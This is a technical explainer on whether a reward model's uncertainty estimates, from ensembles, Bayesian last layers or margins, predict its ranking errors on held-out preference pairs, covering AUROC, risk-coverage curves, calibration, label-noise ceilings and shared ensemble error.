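# Does a reward model's uncertainty predict its errors? Evidence from held-out preference data and how to test it

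## Reward models, their uncertainty and their errors

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs the reward. Developers use rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that earn higher rewards, and in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n responses and the user gets the one with the highest reward.

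Errors in the reward directly affect both, and they are common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes to compare summaries of Reddit posts. On held-out comparisons, the average model agreed with the human label 65.8% of the time at the smallest size and 71.4% at the largest. For replies from a chat assistant, the figures were 66.7% and 69.2%.

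Many methods therefore estimate the uncertainty of each reward, in the hope that most of the wrong rankings will be among the uncertain ones. A reward model's accuracy does not show whether this holds on held-out pairs. If a model ranks 70% of those pairs correctly, its uncertainty may or may not be higher on the 30% it gets wrong.

### Training on preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, two responses A and B, and a label that records which one the annotator preferred. Almost all reward models link rewards to labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

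P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. The model's confidence on a pair is the larger of the two probabilities, which is the one for the response it ranks higher.

Training lowers the log loss, which for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 if it favors the recorded label and 1.31 if it favors the other response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. This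 causes considerable problems for uncertainty estimates.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, reach the same formula another way. They model an annotator's impression of a response as its reward plus random noise, and the annotator picks the response with the higher impression. If the noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the noise has the same size for every response, the model can represent a pair that splits annotators only by shrinking the margin. Training labels often hide such splits anyway. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a pair where 51% of people would prefer one response and a pair where 99% would can both enter training with the same hard label.

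### Label noise and epistemic uncertainty

A reward model may give a pair a probability of 0.5 because annotators are evenly split on it, in which case more data would not change the prediction. This is label noise (often called aleatoric uncertainty), the variation in labels that would remain even if the model had the true preference probability. Or the training data may have contained nothing like the pair, so that the 0.5 is little more than a default. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and which more data could reduce.

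With several plausible models in hand there is an exact way to divide the total. Let p be the probability that one model gives to A, and p̄ the average over the models. Since the label is either 1 or 0, its variance under the averaged prediction is p̄(1 − p̄), and

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p)

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives the general version of this identity and a parallel one for entropy. The first term in each is the spread between the models, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average label noise the models predict. If two models both predict 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is label noise. If one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is label noise. The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

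The identity holds for any set of models, however accurate they are. If they all make the same mistake on a pair, the first term is zero, just as it would be if the data had settled the answer. The relative size of the terms also matters. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) judged that label noise in comparisons of summaries varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part.

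### Where the uncertainty comes from

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure the spread of their predictions. Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random last layer, and fine-tuned all of each copy's weights on its own random half of the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed, so that the ensemble members would differ in more than their fine-tuning.

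Training many whole models takes a lot of compute, so some ensembles share one large network and vary only a small part of it. That part may be an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights spread through the layers, or the head that turns the network's final representation into a score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, put ten linear heads on a single frozen two-billion-parameter model, which left 20,480 weights to train. Dropout at prediction time uses a single model. The user runs it several times, switching off a random part of the network on each run, and treats the runs as members of an ensemble.

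A Bayesian last layer replaces the single best set of final-layer weights with a probability distribution over possible weights. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a response is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the network's representation of the prompt and response, and H accumulates the differences between the two representations in each training pair. The uncertainty is large when z points in a direction along which the representations in each pair hardly differed. It therefore measures how well the training data cover that direction, and the labels affect it only indirectly.

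Other reward models output a spread directly. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a head that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several rated qualities, such as helpfulness, and treat the variance as label noise. They also train three such models and use the disagreement among them to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a related design that predicts quantiles of the reward.

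*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that learns a mean and a variance from preference pairs alone. The paper explains how the variance emerges from the shape of the sigmoid, which is concave for positive margins and convex for negative ones. As a result, a smaller variance raises the likelihood of the label when the model ranks a training pair correctly, and a larger variance raises it when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Training therefore links predicted variance to error, but only on the training pairs.

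Fang and colleagues prove that if rewards are Gaussian, preference pairs alone cannot determine the overall scale of the variance, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number changes none of the preference probabilities. A predicted standard deviation of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. To fix the scale, they add two coarse quality labels for individual responses, one for whether the response clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar.

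The last measure is the margin itself, or equivalently the confidence. It requires no extra computation, and a margin near zero is a natural warning sign. But it combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number, as the two-model example showed.

### Why the pair is the unit

Most of these methods produce an uncertainty for each response. The error in question belongs to a pair, and going from one to the other is less innocent than it looks. Suppose three reward models score three responses to the same prompt:

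| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Margin A − B | Margin A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | −5 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Every response has a standard deviation of 3. For A against B, every model gives a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.73. For A against C, the average margin is also 1, but one model gives a probability near 1 that C is better and another gives a probability near 1 that A is better. The response-level figures are the same for both pairs, but the covariances differ. The variance of a margin is the sum of the two responses' variances minus twice their covariance, which gives 9 + 9 − 18 = 0 for the first pair and 9 + 9 + 18 = 36 for the second.

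The models' rewards in columns A and B differ only by a constant, which the training loss ignores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that uncertainty about a single response's reward is ill-defined when the data are preferences. Even unlimited data would not determine which of the equivalent reward functions training returns, so a high variance may reflect real uncertainty or just different arbitrary offsets. They train a model that takes both responses together and outputs the margin between them, then compute the epistemic uncertainty of that margin.

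Eisenstein and colleagues keep separate scores and remove most of the freedom instead. They add to the loss a small multiple of (r_A + r_B)² for each training pair, which pulls the two rewards towards opposite sides of zero. If this worked perfectly on A and B, all three models would score them 0.5 and −0.5, and the spurious spread would vanish. *RewardUQ* centres its ensembles in the same way and calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Centring matters even more there because *RewardUQ* builds an interval around each response's reward and counts the ensemble as confident about a pair only if the two intervals do not overlap. With intervals of one standard deviation either side, uncentred scores would put A between 2 and 8 and B between 1 and 7, so the ensemble would count as unconfident even though all three models prefer A. The penalty acts only on training pairs, so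 some offset may remain on new prompts.

Banerjee and colleagues checked how much of the spread among their ten heads was only offset, using four sets of pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The variance of the reward for the preferred response averaged above 4 in each set. The variance of the margin, which would have been zero if the heads differed only by constants, was also substantial. So the heads do disagree about pairs, at least when they share one network, but the test does not show whether they disagree more on the pairs they get wrong.

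Uncertainty about a pair can be measured by the variance of the ensemble members' margins or of their probabilities, and Gleave and Irving use the probabilities. Two members with margins of 4 and 8 differ by less than 0.02 in probability and rank the pair the same way. Members with margins of −1 and 1 are closer on the reward scale, but they differ by 0.46 in probability and rank the pair in opposite ways. This second kind of disagreement is clearly more relevant to predicting wrong rankings.

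### Three meanings of error

"Error", like "uncertainty", has several meanings. A ranking error is a yes-or-no outcome: the reward model scores the response recorded as dispreferred at least as high as the preferred one. The log loss on a held-out pair also uses the recorded label, but it depends on how much probability the model assigned to that label. The third meaning is the distance between the model's probability that response A is preferred and the true preference probability, which is the share of annotators who would choose A. Gleave and Irving measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

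These can come apart badly, as three invented cases show (all probabilities are for response A, and the losses use natural logarithms):

| True probability | Model's probability | Chance of a ranking error | Expected log loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 40% | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The model in the first row predicts the true probability exactly and still makes a ranking error on four labels in ten. The model in the second row is badly overconfident but makes ranking errors just as often. The model in the third row is almost right about the probability, but its ranking is wrong more often than not. The expected log loss equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true label, so it combines the model's own error with noise that no model could remove.

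An uncertainty estimate can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on another. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should correlate with the KL divergence. Confidence can predict ranking errors just by identifying the pairs on which annotators disagree, even if it carries no information about what the model failed to learn. Ordinary preference data give one label per pair and no true probability, so the KL divergence usually cannot be calculated.

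### Uses that assume a link

Several techniques already rely on uncertainty correlating with error. Lou and colleagues propose discarding or penalising rewards with high uncertainty before they reach the language model. Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty for Gaussian-distributed rewards. They replace the reward with its mean minus σ²/2β, where σ² is the variance and β is the strength of the term that keeps the language model close to its starting point. They state that the variance helps only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty, but their paper is a derivation and does not test whether it does.

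The arbitrary constants affect uncertainty penalties and filters differently. If ensemble members differ only by an offset for each prompt, all responses to that prompt have the same variance, so a penalty lowers their scores equally and does not change their order. A filter with a fixed threshold on response-level variance could discard them all, even though the members agree on every ranking.

Label selection also depends on a link between uncertainty and error. Gleave and Irving used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which pairs to send to annotators, on the theory that labels help most where the model has most to learn. Xu and colleagues send uncertain pairs to a slower, stronger language model to judge. They select on epistemic uncertainty because a better judge can do little about pairs on which people really differ. If these uncertainty estimates are unrelated to error,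 the extra work of selecting pairs gains nothing over drawing them at random.

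## How the link is measured and how strong it can be

To test whether uncertainty predicts error, researchers record both for each pair in a held-out set. The uncertainty might be 1 − confidence or the variance of an ensemble's probabilities. The error is either a ranking error, which is 1 if the model ranks the pair wrongly and 0 if it doesn't, or the log loss, which is a positive number. Researchers then summarize the results with one statistic. The usual statistics measure different things, so the same reward model can score well on one and poorly on another. Label noise also limits most of them to surprisingly low values.

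### Correlation and AUROC

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of uncertainty and error divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how close their relationship is to a straight line. A few pairs with very large ensemble variance can dominate it, and it changes if the researcher uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, even though the order of the pairs stays the same. The Spearman correlation avoids both problems by replacing each value with its rank. An uncertainty filter with a threshold also uses only the order, so Spearman is usually more relevant.

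For ranking errors, the error-detection AUROC is easier to interpret. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair the reward model ranks wrongly has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen pair it ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means uncertainty ranks wrong pairs above right ones no better than chance, and 1 means every wrong pair has higher uncertainty than every right one.

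Once the error rate is known, AUROC and Spearman contain the same information. If e is the error rate, A is the AUROC and no two pairs have the same uncertainty, then

Spearman correlation = (2A − 1) × √(3e(1 − e))

This follows because ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12, the error has a variance of e(1 − e), and the average rank of the wrong pairs exceeds that of the right pairs by A − 1/2. An AUROC of 0.72 therefore gives a correlation of 0.33 when the reward model gets 25% of pairs wrong, but only 0.23 when it gets 10% wrong. Even perfect separation gives only 0.75 at the 25% error rate and 0.52 at 10%. A more accurate reward model can therefore have a lower correlation even when its uncertainty separates wrong pairs from right ones just as well.

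Log loss is trickier because it depends on the confidence as well as the label. Suppose a reward model ranks 60% of pairs correctly in one half of the data, where its confidence is 0.6, and 80% correctly in the other half, where its confidence is 0.99. The less confident half has twice as many ranking errors (40% against 20%), but its average log loss is lower (0.67 against 0.93) because each mistake in the more confident half has a log loss of 4.6. Across these pairs, uncertainty therefore correlates positively with ranking errors but negatively with log loss.

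When a model outputs a probability of exactly 0.5, its log loss is 0.69 whichever label the pair has. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) calls such points blind spots. A model that outputs 0.5 for every pair has a perfectly predictable loss, however wrong its probabilities are.

*RewardUQ* uses its rule about overlapping intervals as a single cut-off instead of a full ordering. It compares the share of correctly ranked pairs that count as confident with the share of wrongly ranked pairs that do. If the difference between these shares is d, the AUROC of this yes-or-no measure is (1 + d)/2. To compare methods, though, *RewardUQ* uses a ranking score that also depends on accuracy:

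score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Here T and F are the numbers of correctly and wrongly ranked pairs, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident pairs in each group. If a reward model reports zero uncertainty everywhere, every pair counts as confident. Such a model scores 0.11 if it ranks 60% of pairs correctly and 0.40 if it ranks 80% correctly, although its uncertainty is useless in both cases. A higher score alone is therefore not evidence that uncertainty predicts errors. *RewardUQ* acknowledges this trade-off and accepts it because users also want accuracy.

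### Risk-coverage curves

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher sorts the pairs by uncertainty, keeps a share of them starting with the least uncertain (the coverage), and records the error rate among those kept (the selective risk). Repeating this for every coverage from near zero to 100% gives the curve. If the uncertainty is unrelated to errors, the curve is flat apart from chance variation. The same method works for log loss or any other loss under the general definition in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024).

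The curve shows, for example, how many errors remain after a filter discards the most uncertain 20% of pairs. Papers often report the area under it (AURC) instead, which is the average selective risk over all coverages. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this as the expected risk if someone chose the coverage uniformly at random, which few people do. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the area and the risk at a fixed coverage disagreed in an experiment with dropout, because a method that does best at coverages of 50–70% can have a good area and still do worse than another method at 80%. Someone who intends to keep 80% of pairs should compare the curves at that coverage.

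The area also depends on accuracy. Even if every wrong pair came last, the curve would rise once only wrong pairs were left to add, and its area would be e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate. Subtracting this best possible area gives the excess AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, then divides the excess by the difference between the areas for random and perfect ordering. This relative AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one.

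Neither adjustment corrects the area's uneven weighting of errors. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites the AURC as an average loss in which an error on a given pair has a weight of −ln(x), where x is the fraction of pairs on which the model is at least as confident. The weight is 0.69 at the median confidence and 4.6 at the boundary of the most confident 1%. With 1,000 pairs, an error on the most confident pair adds as much to the area as about eleven errors near the median.

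*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example with 20 predictions in which one method has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another but a better AURC. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. The method with higher accuracy and AUROC made 446 errors, and four confident ones produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label. This is worrying for preference data, because many labels are close to coin flips and a good reward model will sometimes be confidently right about a pair with a bad label.

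Their replacement, the AUGRC, averages a different quantity over the coverages: the share of all pairs, including discarded ones, that are both wrong and kept. It weights an error in proportion to its rank, so an error on the most confident pair counts about twice as much as one at the median. It also has a simple formula, with A for the AUROC and e for the error rate:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × e(1 − e) + e²/2

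Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the choice between AURC and AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. For a fixed reward model, the formula implies that AUGRC and AUROC rank uncertainty measures identically, so AUROC is enough to compare how well different measures predict that model's errors. AUGRC is mainly useful when accuracy varies as well.

These areas reflect how serious an error is only if the loss does. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have equal AURCs even when one makes much more serious errors, and that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from a measure based on seriousness. A reward model does less damage by misranking two equally good summaries than by ranking dangerous medical advice first, but both count as one ranking error.

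When pairs have the same uncertainty, the curve also depends on the arbitrary order in which the software lists them. If five reward models vote on each pair, for example, the split can only be 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so very many pairs are tied. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates confidence scores for image classifiers, solves this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group.

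### Calibration is a different property

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The researcher sorts pairs into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so if the researcher bins the predicted probability that the first response wins, every label is 1 and even a perfect model looks badly calibrated. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, and flipping the label for the reversed copy. Binning by confidence, as in the formula above, also avoids the problem.

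A low ECE does not show that uncertainty ranks errors well. A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly and has a confidence of 0.75 on every pair has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. If another model with the same accuracy has a confidence of 0.52 on every pair it ranks correctly and 0.51 on every pair it gets wrong, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is above 0.2 with any reasonable bins. Gleave and Irving found a milder mismatch between calibration and error ranking in practice. Their ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.36 with the distance from the true probability.

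Recalibration usually doesn't change how pairs are ranked by confidence. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides every margin by the same positive number. Dividing by 2 turns margins of 1 and 3 into 0.5 and 1.5, and confidences of 0.73 and 0.95 into 0.62 and 0.82. The ECE may improve a lot, but the second pair still ranks higher, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve do not change.

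Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this argument in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* for any calibration method that preserves the order of the scores. They note that temperature scaling can reorder predictions slightly when there are many classes, but it cannot do so when a single reward model compares two responses. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks but left their risk-coverage performance largely unchanged. Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence, which removes the order within the bin.

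Calibration is also averaged over all the pairs in a bin, so it can miss differences in error rate within the bin. For example, a bin might hold 1,000 pairs, all with a confidence of 0.7. If the model is wrong on 25% of the half where the ensemble members mostly agree and 35% of the half where they strongly disagree, its overall error rate is 30%. The ECE is then zero, even though disagreement gives information about errors that confidence doesn't.

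### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Suppose a reward model gives the true preference probability for every pair, so it has no epistemic uncertainty and no model could do better. How well would its remaining uncertainty predict its ranking errors?

How strong the link can be depends on how the true probabilities are spread. If a model's probabilities are correct and its confidence is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1, then its uncertainty, u = 1 − confidence, is uniform between 0 and 0.5. The probability that the model misranks a pair is that pair's u.

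The error rate is the average of u, which is 0.25.

For the correlation, the average of u × error is the average of u², because the error is 1 with probability u. The covariance is therefore the average of u² minus the square of the average of u, which is just the variance of u: 0.5²/12 = 0.0208. The variance of the error is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The correlation is

0.0208 / (√0.0208 × √0.1875) = √(0.0208 / 0.1875) = 0.33

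For the AUROC, we need the distribution of u among wrong and right pairs. Its density over all pairs is 2. Among wrong pairs it is 2u/0.25 = 8u, and among right pairs it is 2(1 − u)/0.75 = (8/3)(1 − u). The share of right pairs with an uncertainty below u is then (8/3)(u − u²/2), so

AUROC = ∫ 8u × (8/3)(u − u²/2) du, from 0 to 0.5, = 13/18 = 0.72

If a filter keeps the most confident share k of the pairs, their values of u run from 0 to k/2, and their error rate is k/4. Keeping half of the pairs therefore cuts the error rate from 25% to 12.5%. The area under this curve (AURC) is 0.125. A random ordering would give 0.25 and a perfect one 0.034, so the relative AURC is 0.42. The AUGRC is 0.083, whether computed from its definition or from the formula of Traub and colleagues.

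These numbers are for a model with nothing left to learn. A perfect ordering would require predicting every annotator's choice correctly, which is impossible from the prompt and the responses. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap between a real risk-coverage curve and a perfect one by a sum of terms, one of which is this label noise, which no classifier can remove. At 50% coverage in the example, the perfect ordering has no errors and the ideal reward model has an error rate of 12.5%, a difference due entirely to label noise.

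The same steps give the ceiling for other spreads of the true probability:

| Confidence of a model that gives the true probabilities | Error rate | Correlation | AUROC | Error rate in the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0.5 and 1 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.72 | 12.5% |
| Uniform between 0.5 and 0.8 | 35% | 0.18 | 0.61 | 27.5% |
| 0.5 on half the pairs, 1 on the rest | 25% | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0% |

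The error rate in the second row is close to that of the smallest reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries. If the true preferences in that data were distributed as in this row, the AUROC could not exceed 0.61. The first and third rows have the same error rate but very different ceilings, so accuracy alone does not determine how strong the link can be. Estimating the ceiling requires knowing roughly how often annotators disagree about each pair.

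More generally, the highest possible Pearson correlation with ranking errors is the standard deviation of the true error probability divided by √(e(1 − e)), where e is the error rate. A worse reward model can have a higher maximum. For example, reversing the first model's ranking in the table on a random tenth of the pairs raises its error rate to 30%. The true error probability then runs from 0 to 1, because some reversed pairs are almost certain to be wrong, and the highest possible correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.45. An uncertainty measure that could identify the reversed pairs could therefore have a higher correlation than any measure could achieve on the original model. So a high correlation may partly reflect a reward model that makes many avoidable mistakes, and comparing correlations across reward models is risky.

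Switching to log loss does not help much. For the ideal model with uniform confidence, the best predictor of the loss on a pair is the entropy of the predicted probability. Across pairs, the entropy has a standard deviation of 0.187 and the loss has one of 0.5, so their correlation is 0.37.

This ceiling does not apply when error is measured as the distance from a known true probability. That distance doesn't depend on which label an annotator gave, so a correlation of 1 is possible in principle. Noisy labels therefore can't explain why Gleave and Irving found a correlation of only 0.36. With ranking errors, however, a correlation of 0.33 might be the highest possible.

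In practice a different limit remains, because epistemic uncertainty describes the likely size of an error and the actual error is a single draw. Suppose the error in each margin is Gaussian with mean zero, the uncertainty measure gives its variance exactly, and those variances are spread uniformly between zero and some maximum. The Pearson correlation between the variance and the squared error is again only 1/3, because the error is often small by chance even when the variance is large. Gleave and Irving used Spearman correlation and the KL divergence, so 1/3 is not a ceiling for their figure, but the example is a reason not to expect a correlation close to 1 even from an excellent measure.

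### Does disagreement add anything to confidence?

Confidence takes no extra computation and usually predicts some errors, so a fair test of disagreement is whether it predicts ranking errors among pairs with the same confidence.

A raw correlation between ensemble disagreement and errors cannot show whether disagreement adds information beyond confidence, because the two overlap. Members that disagree strongly tend to have an average predicted probability near 0.5, and they cannot disagree by much if that average is 0.99. Disagreement could therefore have a respectable AUROC just by identifying the pairs whose average is close to 0.5.

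Suppose the averaged probability is calibrated at every level of disagreement, so that among all pairs with averaged probability p̄ for response A and disagreement d, annotators prefer A with frequency p̄, whatever d is. If p̄ is above 0.5, the ensemble ranks A higher and makes a ranking error when the annotator chooses B, which happens with frequency 1 − p̄. If p̄ is below 0.5, the error frequency is p̄. In both cases the error frequency equals 1 − confidence, regardless of d. Disagreement then adds no information about ranking errors beyond what confidence provides, even if its raw correlation with them is high.

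A logistic regression on held-out pairs tests whether this is so. With c for the confidence of the averaged prediction, fit

log odds of a ranking error = a + b × ln((1 − c)/c) + g × d

If the averaged probability is calibrated at every level of disagreement, then a = 0, b = 1 and g = 0. If a or b differs but g is zero, the confidence needs recalibrating and disagreement is still redundant. A positive g means that when its members disagree, the ensemble is wrong more often than its confidence implies. In the earlier example with a confidence of 0.7, the log odds of an error were −1.10 when the members mostly agreed and −0.62 when they did not, so g times the difference in disagreement would be 0.48. The gain is modest. A measure that only separated those two groups would have an AUROC of 0.56 among those pairs.

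In this test, the confidence must come from the ensemble's averaged prediction. If it comes from one member, disagreement can appear to add information that averaging alone would have supplied. In experiments on CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that ensembles of five networks improved the ranking of errors more than any other method they tried, which they attribute to averaging. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that an ensemble's diversity did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that a larger single model could match the ensemble's benefits.

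The relation between confidence and errors may also be curved. If it is, d can pick up the curvature, and g will then differ from zero even if d adds nothing to what confidence already predicts. Replacing the second term with a flexible curve fixes this. Finally, the regression with d should predict errors better than the one without it on pairs that weren't used to fit either regression, and by more than sampling error could explain.

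Risk-coverage areas can also be misleading here. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends the AURC to filters with two scores and a threshold for each, which would suit confidence and disagreement. The two-score area is never worse than the one-score area, because the filter can always ignore the second score. An improvement on the pairs used to choose the thresholds therefore isn't evidence that the second score is informative, so the thresholds need to come from separate data.

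If g is positive, a natural next step is to use the regression's output as the new confidence. Gollakota and colleagues formalize this by starting from the loss that a model's own probabilities imply, which for log loss is the entropy, and asking when another predictor can estimate the actual loss better. They prove that a predictor with a real advantage reveals groups of inputs on which the model is miscalibrated, and that such groups make an advantage possible. Their main results cover losses such as log loss and squared error, for which the true probability is the best prediction, and they treat other losses separately. In their experiments, the advantage grew with the miscalibration.

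If disagreement predicts a reward model's loss better than the model's confidence does, it can also be used to correct that confidence. After a full correction, disagreement would not improve the prediction any further. If the corrected probability of a ranking error is above 0.5, reversing the ranking is better than discarding the pair.

Disagreement may still predict the distance from the true probability when g is zero. Consider two groups of pairs on which an ensemble's averaged probability for response A is 0.7:

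| | Members' probabilities | True probabilities | Ranking errors | Average KL divergence | Two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | All 0.7 | 0.7 on every pair | 30% | 0 | 42% |
| Group 2 | 0.4 for half the members, 1 for the rest | 0.4 on half the pairs, 1 on the rest | 30% | 0.27 | 24% |

The average is calibrated in both groups, so knowing the disagreement does not help to predict ranking errors. But the prediction of 0.7 is right for every pair in group 1 and wrong for every pair in group 2. On half of group 2, the ensemble gives the higher score to the response that most annotators would reject. More data could correct these predictions, so disagreement would be a good guide to which pairs to label, even though it fails the test of added value for ranking errors.

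*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which this always works. Among all the inputs that receive the same set of member predictions, the true probabilities must be distributed the same way as those predictions, as they are in both groups here. The entropy version of ensemble disagreement then equals the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the averaged prediction. For group 2, both are 0.27.

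They also show why ordinary preference data, with one label per pair, cannot be used to check this condition. In both groups, 70% of the labels are A. A second, independent label on each pair would distinguish the groups, because the two annotators would disagree on 42% of the pairs in group 1 and 24% in group 2.

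## The theory of when disagreement between models tracks error

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can reveal only errors that they don't all make. If five reward models all overrate long answers by the same amount, they will agree even on pairs where this bias makes them all prefer the wrong answer. How well disagreement predicts error therefore depends on how much error the models share, and on whether they also disagree on the pairs where their shared errors are large.

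### Shared error and own error

Suppose K reward models each predict a margin for the same pair. The margin from model k is

m_k = m* + c + u_k

Here m* is the true margin, c is the error that all the models share on this pair, and u_k is the model's own error. The own errors have mean zero and variance v, and they are independent of one another. Averaging the K margins shrinks the own errors but leaves c as it was, so

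expected squared error of the average = c² + v/K

The sample variance of the margins estimates v alone, because m* and c are the same in every margin and cancel. With ten members, c = 2 and v = 1, the expected squared error is 4.1. If c were 0, it would be 0.1, but the expected disagreement is 1 in both cases.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives this split for ensembles of reward models and of language models that act as judges. It also expresses the split in terms of ρ, the average correlation between the members' errors. If those errors have equal variance, averaging K members reduces the variance only as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones would. At ρ = 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and no ensemble, however large, reduces it more than two independent ones would.

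The shared error of an ensemble's members cannot be identified from their scores alone. If a response were truly better by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. Measuring the shared error therefore requires information from outside the ensemble. Researchers often use one stronger judge, but that judge's noise enters every member's measured error equally, so it can't be distinguished from shared error. With two outside judges whose errors are independent, researchers can measure the members' errors against each judge and take the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which excludes both judges' noise.

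Both kinds of error vary from pair to pair. Writing s² for the expected squared shared error on a pair, the covariance across pairs between v and the squared error of the average is

Cov(v, s²) + Var(v)/K

The second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. In a large ensemble, disagreement therefore predicts error only if shared errors tend to be larger where own errors are larger. The table shows three cases for an ensemble of five with Gaussian errors, where v is 1 on half the pairs and 4 on the other half:

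| Shared error (s²) | Mean squared error where v = 1 | Mean squared error where v = 4 | Correlation of v with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 on every pair | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| Equal to v | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.34 |
| 4 where v = 1, and 1 where v = 4 | 4.2 | 1.8 | −0.25 |

The ensemble is equally accurate in all three cases, with an overall mean squared error of 3. In the first case, raising the number of members to 20 would make the ensemble more accurate but its disagreement even less informative, with errors of 2.55 and 2.7. The third case could arise if every member had learned the same shortcut, because they would agree most closely on the pairs where the shortcut caused errors.

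### What the members have in common

There is good reason to hope for the second case. Where training pairs are scarce, they constrain each member only weakly, so each member's own errors are large. Scarce data also fail to correct any mistaken default the members inherited, so their shared errors may be large too.

Some errors that reward models share have little to do with scarce preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on pretrained Llama and Gemma models by having them score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt. The two families' scores reflected systematically different values. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. The members of an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model would probably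 share that model's biases, so disagreement among them would not reveal those biases.

The members of Gleave and Irving's ensemble differed only in their last layers and in which half of the training data they were trained on, so they shared whatever they inherited from the pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving suspected that this shared inheritance caused their negative results, which is one reason to try ensembles whose members come from different pretraining seeds.

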